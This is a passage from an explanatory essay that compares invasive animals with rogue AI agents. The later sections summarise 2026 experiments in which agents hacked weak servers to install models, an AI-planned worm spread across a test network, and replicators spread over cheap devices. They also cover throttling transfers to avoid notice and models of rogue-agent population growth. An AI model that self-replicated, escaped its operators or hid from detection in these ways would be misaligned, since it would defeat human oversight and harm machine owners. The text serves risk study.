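These requirements interact. A small gap in the bait may not matter if trappers return quickly and find the survivors, as they did on Lord Howe Island. A few new arrivals may not matter if inspectors destroy each infestation before it spreads. But in a city full of rats, people have to clear sites faster than rats colonise them, as in the Levins model.

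People must also agree to do the work and keep paying for it. Poison can kill native birds, residents may object to bait near their homes, and one owner who refuses access can leave a refuge for the last few rats. After an island is clear, people still have to inspect ships. South Georgia had rats for two centuries partly because nobody had the means or the will to treat the whole island. The rats did not become harder to kill in that time, and helicopters, better poisons and enough money eventually made it possible to reach them.

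## Which traits separate lasting invaders from those that collapsed

Rats, house mice and house sparrows all live around people, eat many kinds of food and breed at least fairly fast, but these traits do not guarantee that an invader will last. The crested myna, a black bird from China that ate almost anything and nested in the eaves of city buildings, multiplied into the thousands in Vancouver but died out there about a century after it arrived.

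### The claim and its premises

Johnston and Garrett's *Population Trends of Introduced Birds in Western North America* (1994) covers more than 80 introduced species, about half of which still had breeding populations. Successful species tended to produce many young, have large native ranges, and be good at using resources that people produce. People had also often introduced them several times. Johnston and Garrett warn that no single trait guarantees success.

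A link between a trait and successful invasion is evidence that the trait helps species last only if four conditions hold. The trait must be more common among invaders that lasted than among those that vanished. It must have caused the difference itself, rather than accompanied another cause, such as the number of animals people released. It must help a species survive for centuries as well as establish. And the species must keep the trait in its new home. A bird that raises three broods a year in a warm country, for example, may raise only one in a cool one.

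A trait is necessary if no invader lasts without it, and sufficient if every invader that has it lasts. One clear counterexample disproves either claim. A trait that is only helpful raises the odds of lasting, and we can't measure that effect without counting both successes and failures.

Fast breeding, a broad diet and living near people don't look necessary for an invader to last. Sika deer bear one calf a year and have lived in Britain since 1860. Monarch butterflies reached Australia and New Zealand in the 19th century and still breed there, though their caterpillars eat little besides milkweed. Rabbits have lived across much of Australia since the 19th century, mostly far from towns. All three species have lasted less than two centuries, but about as long as the house sparrow has in America.

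To find out whether the traits are sufficient, we need invaders that had them and collapsed anyway.

### The crested myna in Vancouver

According to the University of British Columbia's Beaty Museum, the Vancouver mynas came from one or two pairs of pet birds released before 1897. By 1925 a local naturalist put their number at 6,000 to 7,000, and an estimate from about 1927 was 20,000. If four birds became 20,000 in thirty years, the population grew by about a third a year.

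Wood (1924), in *The Starling Family at Home and Abroad*, expected this "prolific and resourceful" bird to breed in the hundreds of thousands and spread along the Pacific coast. He thought the food, climate and nest sites suited it and no enemy was likely to stop it.

The US government was worried enough to send a biologist. Scheffer and Cottam (1935), in *The Crested Myna, or Chinese Starling, in the Pacific Northwest*, confirmed that the bird was a generalist. They examined the stomachs of 117 adults and found that garbage made up 43% of the food in May but almost none of it in August, when the birds switched to fruit. In September they ate more house flies, mostly larvae and pupae, than all other food combined. Mynas nested in chimneys, drain spouts and old woodpecker holes, and their main winter roost was at one of the busiest street corners in the city.

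But Scheffer and Cottam thought the population had stopped growing and was probably shrinking. In December 1931 they counted no more than 500 birds at the main roost, where an observer had estimated 1,200 in 1920. They suggested several reasons. People were clearing the dead tree stumps where mynas nested, and the birds were losing the grain in horse dung, as house sparrows did when cars replaced horses. The climate was also much cooler than in southern China. One pair took 66 days from first appearing at a nest box to raising independent young, which left little time for a second brood in a season of 10 to 12 weeks. In China the species reportedly raises two or three broods.

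The crested myna population had fallen to an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 by 1960. Vancouver's Christmas bird count averaged about 590 mynas in 1957–61, more than 750 in 1967–71 and 18 in 1987–91. Animal People's *R.I.P. Vancouver crested mynas* (2003) reports that the last two died in February 2003.

The most popular explanation for the mynas' decline is competition from the European starling, a relative that reached Vancouver around 1950. LOST Magazine describes starlings taking the mynas' food and nest sites. Competition probably contributed, but the mynas seem to have started declining about twenty years before the starlings arrived, and the Christmas counts held up for twenty years afterwards. Starlings may have won because they were better suited to the climate. Johnson investigated whether mynas were less suited to local temperatures in *Thermal adaptation in North American Sturnidae*,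 because starlings had colonised the region much more successfully.

The mynas also had no other North American population that could replace the Vancouver birds once they died out. Even near their peak, most mynas lived within an area about 20 miles across. An observer saw twelve in Washington State in 1929, but they were gone when he returned.

### The budgerigar in Florida

Budgerigars, small Australian parrots that people keep as pets, began breeding on Florida's Gulf coast after escapes and deliberate releases in the 1950s and 1960s. Their numbers peaked in the late 1970s, perhaps at more than 20,000, and fell sharply in the early 1980s. By the 1990s only small groups remained north of Tampa, and the last known birds disappeared in 2014.

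In good conditions, budgerigars can raise several broods a year, and the young can breed before they are a year old. The Florida birds lived in suburbs, where they ate from garden feeders and used nest boxes. Budgerigars live mainly on seeds, so their diet was much less flexible than that of mynas.

The ornithologist Bill Pranty, who documented the rise and fall of Florida's budgerigars, considered competition with house sparrows for nest holes a likely cause of the decline. But sparrows had lived in Florida for decades before the budgerigars multiplied, so either the competition must have intensified as suitable holes filled up or something else changed. Cold winters and disease are also possible causes. If people released fewer budgerigars after the 1970s, the population may also have lost a supply of new birds that had been offsetting its losses.

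Johnston and Garrett report that budgerigars also failed to establish a lasting population in southern California, where they had nested by the early 1970s.

Living around people also exposes an invader to competition, because towns attract other species that use the same food and nesting holes. A budgerigar in a suburb, for example, has to compete with one of the world's most successful town birds.

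### The Argentine ant in New Zealand

Biologists first found Argentine ants in New Zealand in 1990, in Auckland. The ants eat insects, household scraps and the sugary liquid that aphids produce. Their colonies contain many egg-laying queens and can grow very large. Queens seldom start colonies far from the old nest on their own, but people carry them long distances in pot plants, rubbish and freight.

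In 2012 Cooling, Lester and two other biologists reported the results of revisiting sites where Argentine ants had been living. The ants had collapsed at 40% of the sites, and the researchers estimated that a population survived for 14.1 years on average. Other ant species had at least partly recovered where the Argentine ants had gone. Surveys like this record only which sites have ants, so there is no peak figure to compare with the mynas' 20,000.

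Nobody has established why the ant populations in New Zealand collapsed. Populations lasted longer in warmer, drier places, so climate probably affects their survival. The ants also have little genetic diversity, which could make them more vulnerable to disease, but the researchers did not identify a disease that had killed them.

Argentine ants have collapsed at individual sites in New Zealand but still live in the country. If the risk of collapse at a site stayed constant and the ants survived there for 14 years on average, they would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of lasting two centuries at that site. But new infestations can replace the ones that die out, as happens with rats in a town.

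### How the house sparrow compares

The scores below are rough judgements for the place named, not for the species everywhere.

| | House sparrow, North America | Crested myna, Vancouver | Budgerigar, Florida | Argentine ant, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breeding | Medium: two or three broods a year | Low: usually one brood | High: several broods possible | High: many queens per colony |
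| Generalism | High | High | Low: mainly seeds | High |
| Living alongside people | High | High | High | Medium: common in towns, but can live elsewhere |
| Competition | Medium: house finches in the east | High: starlings, from about 1950 | High: sparrows and starlings | Unclear |
| Climate match | Good in most regions | Poor | Mixed | Mixed: better in warm, dry places |
| Separate populations | Very many, across a continent | One small area | One stretch of coast | Many sites, most short-lived |
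| Outcome | Still widespread after 175 years | Extinct after about a century | Extinct after about 60 years | Collapsed at many sites, but still present |

The three traits don't explain the outcomes well. The sparrow breeds more slowly than the budgerigar and the ant, and it is no more of a generalist than the myna. The myna was both a generalist and closely tied to people, so those two traits together are not enough for an invader to last. The ant comes nearest to having all three. Its local populations often failed, but the species has not yet died out in New Zealand, so none of these cases is a perfect example of an invader with all three traits vanishing from a whole country.

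Climate and the number of separate populations fit the outcomes better, but four species are too few to show that these factors matter. If we tossed a coin to score each species "high" or "low" on each of six irrelevant factors, there would be a 55% chance that at least one factor perfectly separated the sparrow from the other three.

Common mynas, relatives of the crested myna, provide some independent evidence that climate matters. In the 1870s people released them in Dunedin and Christchurch, in southern New Zealand. Beauchamp (2021), in *Decline in common mynas (Acridotheres tristis) between 1971 and 2019*, explains that these areas were generally unfavourable for the birds. People took their descendants to the North Island, where the mynas gradually moved north and have lasted. The species had the same diet and lived near people in both places, but the north is warmer.

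Separate populations can help an invader last because they may not all decline at once. In Spokane, Washington, the Christmas count of house sparrows fell from an average of 1,525 in 1957–61 to 226 in 1967–71, then rose to about 1,200 by 1987–91. In Salt Lake City, the average was still about 2,500 in 1967–71 but fell to about 830 by 1982–86. These figures are not adjusted for the number of birdwatchers, so some of the changes may not be real. If the trends are roughly right, the two populations were smallest at different times.

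A species can last with only one population, however. Stanford University's *Avian Invaders* describes how the Eurasian tree sparrow, released in St Louis in 1870, stayed largely around the city for almost a century before it began to spread. It has lived in North America for more than 150 years.

### What the large surveys measured

We need many more than four species to find out what improves an invader's odds, although four can disprove a rule. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) studied all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. They tested 20 possible influences, including diet, body size, life history and how much effort people put into introducing the species.

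Introduction effort and association with people were the strongest predictors for all three groups of animals. Both still mattered after the analysis accounted for the other factors, so species linked to people did not succeed only because people had moved more of them. This is the best statistical evidence for any of the three traits.

Jeschke and Strayer measured whether people introduced a species to the other continent, whether it established and whether it spread, but not how long it lasted afterwards. Their category of human-associated species includes pets and domestic animals as well as commensals, so both a budgerigar and a house sparrow would qualify.

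In *Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds*, Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) studied what happened after establishment, using Christmas bird counts of 68 introduced populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. They defined a collapse as a 90% fall within ten years, after which the population stayed that low for at least three years.

Of the 68 populations, 44 had declined at some point and 16 had collapsed. The collapses took less than four years on average. Four of the 16 populations later recovered, six stayed at or below the collapse threshold, and the other six partly recovered before dying out or declining again. Collapse may not be limited to invaders, since three of 12 declining native bird populations in Hawaii also met the definition of collapse.

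House sparrows did not collapse in any of the three places where Aagaard and Lockwood studied them, but they came close. They fell by 97% in about four years in Los Angeles and by 99% in about nine years in Miami, but neither decline counted as a collapse because neither population stayed that low for three years. In Hawaii they fell by 96%, but over 17 years, which was too slow to count. The sparrows may have recovered quickly, or a few bad counts may have made stable populations look as if they had crashed.

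The common myna in Hawaii is another reason for caution. It had the highest peak count in the study, and its numbers then apparently fell by 99.85%, yet mynas are still common there. Aagaard and Lockwood's statistical model allowed for counting errors but may not have removed all of them. Comparing a peak with a later low also tends to exaggerate declines, as the earlier simulations of busts showed.

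A slow disappearance does not meet the definition of collapse. Spotted doves in Los Angeles fell by 99.95%, but over 35 years. Vancouver's crested mynas took about 15 years to fall by 90% after the late 1960s, judging by five-year averages, so they would not have counted as collapsed even though they were on their way to extinction.

Aagaard and Lockwood did not directly test breeding rate, generalism or association with people. They compared taxonomic orders, partly because birds in different orders tend to breed at different speeds, and found that order explained little of the variation in how severe and rapid the declines were. This is only weak evidence against a role for fast breeding, because they compared few orders and breeding speed varies within each.

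### Why the survivors can mislead us

People choose rats and sparrows as examples because they survived. If people introduced 100 species, 80 that live near people and 20 that don't, and half of each group lasted, 40 of the 50 survivors would live near people. Someone who looked only at the survivors might conclude that living near people helped them last, even though it made no difference.

Selection starts before any animal is released. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that people had introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates of one continent to the other. About half of those established, and about half of the established species spread. So only about 1 in 80 native species completed all three steps, and by far the biggest reduction came at the first, because people moved so few species, deliberately or by accident.

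Species that live near people get more chances to board a ship or escape from a cage. Researchers can adjust for this if they know how many animals arrived, but nobody recorded most of the mice that arrived in cargo. The same problem affects plants. *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands* found more established non-native species on islands where people had altered more of the land, but concluded that land use was probably a stand-in for the number of introductions.

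New arrivals can hide the loss of rats from a town, and they also complicate the record of escaped pet birds. Johnston and Garrett could not tell whether some of the parrots living wild around Los Angeles descended from those seen in the 1960s and early 1970s or from birds that escaped later. In the 1980s, one type of parakeet there was replaced by a close relative, probably because pet dealers had started importing birds from a different part of South America.

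Most records are also too short to show whether a species can last for centuries. Of the 16 invasive mammals that Tedeschi and colleagues reviewed, ten first appeared in Europe after 1900. Only one, the chital, a deer from South Asia, had a first record more than two centuries old. A species that arrived in 1980 and is still present has lasted only a few decades, and the crested myna also lasted that long before it died out.

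### A dataset that could settle the question

Researchers would need a list of introductions, including failures, chosen without regard to what happened later. For each one, they would need to know how many animals arrived and when, whether more came afterwards, and when the population died out or was last seen. They would also need repeated surveys, since a species can seem to vanish when people stop looking for it. Strayer and colleagues also call for large, representative, long-term datasets to study population booms and busts.

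Data on breeding rate, diet and dependence on people should come from records made independently of whether the species lasted. Otherwise a biologist may call a species adaptable because it survived. The dataset should include each population's local breeding rate, since the myna's fell so much in Vancouver. It should also include climate, competitors, control efforts and the number of connected populations.

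Survival analysis would suit these data. It estimates the risk of extinction in each year and can include populations that still exist without assuming they will last forever. Researchers could use it to test whether species that depend on people die out less often than other species introduced equally often into similar climates.

Longer records would greatly reduce the number of populations needed. Suppose that populations living near people have a 0.35% yearly risk of extinction and others have a 1% risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 250 independent populations of each kind for ten years, about 70 for forty years, or about 25 for two hundred years.

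Researchers might start with the records of acclimatisation societies, clubs that released foreign animals in New Zealand and Australia in the 19th century. The societies often noted the species, place and number released, and some of their failures are also on record. These records cover about 150 years but contain little about accidental arrivals such as rats. To study those, researchers would need bones from many ports.

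### Ranking the traits

Living alongside people is probably the most helpful of the three traits. It predicts establishment and spread across fish, mammals and birds, and it gives an invader food, shelter and transport. The evidence that it also helps a species last for centuries comes mostly from a few famous survivors. The myna and budgerigar collapsed even though they lived alongside people.

Generalism comes second, by a small margin. It clearly helps when one food disappears, but a varied diet could not protect the myna from a poor climate or a shortage of nest sites. Fast breeding comes third because a moderate rate seems to be enough to get a population started, and the sparrow has lasted even though it breeds more slowly than a mouse. Among mammals, or wherever people kill large numbers every year, fast breeding could easily rank second.

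A suitable climate and many separate populations may matter more than any of these traits. Both fit the sparrow and the myna well, but nobody has tested all five factors together against survival over centuries. We can be fairly confident that none of the three traits guarantees permanence, and moderately confident that living alongside people helps most with establishment and spread. We can't be at all confident about how the rest rank.

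## Whether AI agents can multiply and adapt to different machines

Programs can copy themselves, which is roughly like fast breeding, and some can adjust to many kinds of computer, which is roughly like generalism. AI agents did both in experiments during 2026. But the researchers had made the machines easy to break into, and in some of the best-known results the agent installed a different AI model rather than a copy of itself.

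An AI agent includes a model, which produces text and determines what the agent does next. The model's weights, often billions of numbers that developers adjust in training, determine how it behaves. A harness, which is ordinary software, lets the model run commands and read files. The agent also needs instructions and a computer powerful enough to run it.

A rogue AI agent is one that keeps running without authorisation from its developer or the machine's owner. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM are open-weight models of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private, and customers use those models over the internet.

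### What counts as reproduction

An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up another working copy of itself that can repeat the process. Copying its weights file to a second disk is not enough, because the file does nothing until a program runs it.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar rule to count a population of agents. Moving to another machine or taking over extra computing power adds a member only if it produces another active system that can help add more members. An agent and the subagents it directs count as one member if they act as one system. Existing agents that join also count, so a population could grow by recruiting them, without any agent copying itself.

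Early tests divided self-replication into separate tasks. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests whether agents can obtain resources, copy model weights out of a protected system, set up a copy on a new computer and keep it running. The five models tested could do many of the tasks, but the researchers judged that none was yet a credible threat. AISI points out that passing every task doesn't guarantee success at the whole process. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has only a 35% chance of completing all ten.

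### Copying onto weakly defended servers

In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told agents to break into a second computer and set up a working model and harness there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each target had one simple weakness and no further defences.

The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the agents had no access to Claude's weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying Claude. Any later generations would have been Qwen, which was much less successful at the task than Opus 4.6.

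The table shows most of the results. Models sometimes refused the task, so the last two columns give success rates with and without those refusals. The rate without refusals is a better guide to what an agent could do if it were already trying to spread.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
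| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and got the new model working in 2. An ecologist would call the first step arrival and the last establishment.

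Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the new model answered a request, even if it could not copy itself again. In a separate test of that ability, copies of Qwen3.5-122B made another working copy in 9% of attempts on a second target and 6% on a third. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and, after one instruction, copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. The researchers stopped it after 2 hours 41 minutes. This meets the strict definition of self-replication, but one chain isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed.

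Even a 6% success rate could be enough for a population to grow, because an agent that fails can try another machine. It would need about 17 attempts, on average, to make one copy, which would take less than a day if each attempt took an hour.

The agent would also have to find 17 suitable machines, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In their tests, they gave the agents the target's address, and each target needed a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which few servers on the open internet have. Real servers usually also have more defences than the test machines. The Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes the AI specialist Antoine Casanova-Mazet as calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached".

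These tests measured what agents could do when told to, so they don't show whether agents would try on their own. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

### A worm that plans each attack

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to the next without human help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks use. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine.

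The worm ran 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest line of descent had seven generations.

Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days on average. The worm probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets.

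Many of the infected machines held copies of the worm that could not have spread alone, whereas most rats in a population can breed. The model ran only on machines with a GPU, so copies on other machines sent prompts to a model on one of the GPU machines. Those copies extended the worm's reach, but they would have been unable to plan anything if people had disconnected every GPU machine.

The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after the model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues think that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, which a good harness can supply. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so the experiment can't show how long it would last on a network where people were looking for it.

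### Hardware range as generalism

An agent that needs a GPU is like an animal that can live in only one habitat. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests on a wider range of hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The types included small Jetson computers, Macs and machines with gaming graphics cards, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*.

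The model had to work out how to use each machine, much as a generalist animal changes its behaviour in a new place. But success on eight types of machine doesn't mean success in eight of nine attempts. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech news site Volný, gives a success rate of 45% for setting up a model without notes from earlier attempts. *Claude团队又搞事*, on the Chinese site 华尔街见闻, explains that the nine-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen, was installing a different model, Llama 3.1.

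Zhou and Freeman also bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. No single box could hold the model in memory. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The test shows that the boxes could support a copy, but because people had divided the model among them, it doesn't show that an agent could set one up.

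The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had left unlocked. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), what it set up on the devices was a small version of Llama. GLM-5.2 itself needs far more memory than a TV box has, so it worked from a server elsewhere. GLM-5.2 completed every step of the cycle but did not copy itself, and switching off its server would presumably have ended the spread.

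Zhou and Freeman acknowledge these limits and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton (2026) quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Models that can complete the cycle are still too big for cheap devices, and those that fit make too many mistakes.

They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. That may happen, but GLM-5.2 showed its ability on unlocked devices. An equally capable small model would still have to get into locked ones.

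Saxton ran a very small model, with one billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it a list of three devices it could use, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal test of one model proves little, but an agent that makes such mistakes would struggle to set up a copy of itself.

### Whether large files give agents away

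Even a capable agent might attract attention when it copies itself, because its weights take up a lot of space. The file size is roughly the number of parameters times the memory each one uses. The table shows how long files of different sizes would take to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits per second. The middle two sizes assume half a byte per parameter.

| What the agent sends | Approximate size | Time to send |
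|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes |
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes |
| Model with 26 billion parameters | 13 GB | 1.4 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 13 hours |

An internet provider could notice a TV box sending 4.5 GB to a stranger's house, because that is unusual for a TV box. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between speed and stealth. An agent could hide the transfer by using only 1% of the connection, but the transfer would then take 50 hours.

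Smaller models weaken the objection but don't remove it. A file of a few gigabytes is about the size of a film, and data centres move much larger files every day, so its size alone would not look suspicious on many networks. Air and colleagues found that their agents transferred the weights in several ways. Some agents downloaded them from Hugging Face, so the original machine did not have to send them.

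An agent might also spread without carrying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents whose instructions and memory fit into about 50 kilobytes of text, less than many photographs take up. A copy of such an agent could use a model hosted by a company. Its files would be very hard to spot in transit, but the copy would stop working if the company closed the account it used.

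### How fast a population could grow

Crawley and Tanaka give an equation for the growth rate, *r*, of a population of agents that work separately. With slightly different letters, it is

$$r = \frac{kq - m}{T}.$$

Here *q* is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, and *k* is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds. *T* is how long an attempt takes, and *m* is the share of existing agents lost during that time, for example because people find them or their access to a computer expires.

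Suppose that each success adds one agent, 30% of attempts succeed, and 10% of agents disappear during an attempt that lasts two days. Then

$$r = \frac{1 \times 0.3 - 0.1}{2} = 0.1 \text{ per day},$$

and the population doubles in ln 2/0.1, or about 7 days. If only 8% of attempts succeed, *r* is −0.01 and the population halves about every 69 days. The break-even success rate is *m*/*k*, or 10% in this example.

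Slow copying can turn growth into decline. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to double within days, and Volný reports setup times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model they considered and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. In the example above, people remove 5% of agents a day. If an attempt takes 150 hours instead of two days, each agent adds only 0.048 new agents a day, slightly fewer than the 0.05 removed, so the population slowly shrinks.

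As with animals, a small group of founding agents can still die out by chance. By the earlier formula, a single agent in the first example has a one in three chance that its line will die out. With five founders, the chance that all five lines die out is 0.4%.

### When agents work together

In the equation above, an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is about agents that share their discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board during the Hugging Face attack. If agents in larger groups succeed more often, a small population may shrink while a large population of the same agents grows. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee. It can occur in animals that struggle to find mates when their population is small.

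Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success for a group of *N* agents is

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where *p*₀ is the measured success rate of a group of size *N*₀, and *β* describes how much the agents gain by working together. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. With *β* = 0.035, doubling the group lowers its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The population breaks even at

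$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463.$$

A population that starts with 16 agents could shrink even if one that starts with 500 of the same agents would grow, so a developer who tested only 16 could miss the growth. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks for groups of up to 16 agents and has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change.

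A threshold would also make removal easier. The few rats left on Henderson Island were enough to repopulate it. But if agents had a threshold of 463, people could reduce them to 400 and the rest would tend to die out, as long as conditions stayed the same.

Nobody knows whether real agents have such a threshold, and the predicted number is very sensitive to *β*. Doubling *β* lowers the threshold to about 86, and halving *β* raises it to about 13,400. The evidence that larger groups do better comes from other tasks, such as reproducing software, not from adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory that isn't meant to make precise predictions.

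Two of their assumptions probably make growth look too easy. They assume that one shared success lets every agent in the group add new members, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as many as a group of 100. They also assume that the share of agents lost stays the same as the group grows, although a large group may be easier to notice.

The model also leaves out resource limits, so a population above the threshold grows forever. In reality, suitable machines would run out. Volný reports an Anthropic estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf, which criminals built from more than two million hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of the AI model that ran on the TV boxes. A single copy that doubled every 7 days would reach that number in about four months. After that, *r* would matter much less than the number of usable machines left.

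### How copying differs from breeding

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2026 that AI systems could evolve by natural selection if they reproduced and passed on differences that affected how well they spread. The argument does not require the systems to be alive or to want anything. If some agents make more copies than others, or are harder to shut down, their descendants become more common. People who delete every agent they can find may leave the ones that hide best, just as rat poison left resistant rats alive.

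Adaptation by natural selection requires inherited variation, which arises automatically in mice but not in software. A young mouse inherits a new mixture of genes from two parents, plus a few mutations. A copied weights file is normally identical to the original, because computers detect and correct most copying errors.

Identical copies also share weaknesses. A few mice in a large population may already resist a new poison, but a security update that blocks one copy of an agent may block all of them. Unlike a poisoned mouse, though, a blocked agent may be able to find another approach and try again.

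Agents could also vary in their harnesses and instructions, and someone could retrain a model's weights. Agents can pass on what they learn. According to Volný, setup success in Anthropic's tests rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when the nine-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next. A mouse that learns to avoid a trap can't pass that knowledge on through its genes, although its young may learn by staying near it.

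Such notes could greatly speed up growth. If they raised the overall chance of success by the same proportion, *q* in the earlier example would rise from 0.3 to between 0.41 and 0.56, and the doubling time would fall from about 7 days to between 3 and 4.5 days.

Copying has other advantages over breeding. An agent doesn't need a mate, and its copy can start work at once, while a house mouse needs six to eight weeks to mature. An agent could also share a useful note with every other agent it can contact, including those not descended from it. House mice acquired a gene for poison resistance from another species, but the gene could spread only as fast as the mice bred.

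Selection could be quick if agents differed in useful ways. The 13 generations in the earlier example of poison resistance would take rats about five and a half years, but agents with one generation a week would need three months.

The tests so far provide little evidence of this kind of evolution. Improving through notes is a form of inherited learning, but the experiment did not show better agents displacing worse ones. The longest line of descent in Guan and colleagues' tests had seven generations, all using the same model.

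The biggest improvements in agents have come from developers, who choose which models to train further and release. This is closer to how farmers breed livestock than to how rats evolved resistance. A rogue agent could still benefit by replacing its own model with a newly published one, which would make its descendants more capable without natural selection.

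## Whether AI agents could depend on human infrastructure as rats depend on towns

An AI agent can run only on a computer that people have built, powered and connected. Black rats in northern Europe depended on people almost as completely, and they lasted for centuries partly because people wouldn't destroy their towns to get rid of them. Agents could be just as hard to remove if they got into computers that people can't do without. But computers are easier to inspect than sewers, and people replace most of them within a few years.

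To help readers understand the risks of an AI escape, Perrigo compared rogue agents to invasive species in TIME on 1 September 2026, six days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Others had already made similar comparisons. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) warned of simple programs that go rogue and could choke the internet, and TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reported on a study of AI systems that could evolve. The comparison's usefulness depends on whether agents share the traits that help invasive species last. Living off people seems to be the most helpful of those traits.

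### What an agent needs

To keep running, an agent needs several things every day, and people control nearly all of them.

| Need | Who controls it | How they can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies and the building's owner | Cut the supply or unplug the machine |
| Processors | Cloud companies, businesses and householders | Stop or replace the machine |
| Storage | Usually the same owners | Wipe or remove the disk |
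| A network | Internet providers and whoever runs the local network | Block the traffic or disconnect the machine |
| Money or stolen access | Banks, cloud companies and account holders | Freeze payments, close accounts or change passwords |
| A model | The company that hosts it, unless the agent has its own copy of the weights | Close the account; nobody can recall published weights |

As the last row shows, an agent that has its own weights can keep running whatever the model's developer does, while one that relies on a hosted model stops when the company closes its account. *Personality self-replicators* suggests that agents relying on hosted models could switch to running a model themselves as open-weight models improve.

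An agent could also rent a graphics processor. At $2 an hour, one costs about $1,460 a month, which the agent would have to earn or steal to keep a single copy running. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, thinks an agent could do this. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he describes an agent that has moved to hardware outside its developer's control, where either it pays for the service or the people who pay don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he says. That is true of the developer, but the company that owns the hardware can still shut the agent down if it finds it.

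All such agents would be anthrodependent. Unlike some house mice in New Zealand, they would have no wild habitat. If everyone left a city, most of its computers would stop within days, as the power failed and the back-up generators ran out of fuel. A few machines with solar panels might run for years, until their parts wore out. An agent could end this dependence only by controlling enough mines, factories and robots to make its own hardware, and no agent is close to that.

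A rat or an AI agent can depend on people in general without needing any one person's consent. A rat in a bakery eats the baker's flour without his permission, and if he drives it out, it may find another bakery. Similarly, an agent on a hijacked server runs without the owner's permission, and if the owner removes it, it may find another server.

### Could people get rid of them?

One argument that agents would become entrenched, or too embedded to remove, is that people badly need their computers. In 2024 a faulty software update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Few hospitals or banks would deliberately cause a similar outage to remove an agent that was doing no obvious harm.

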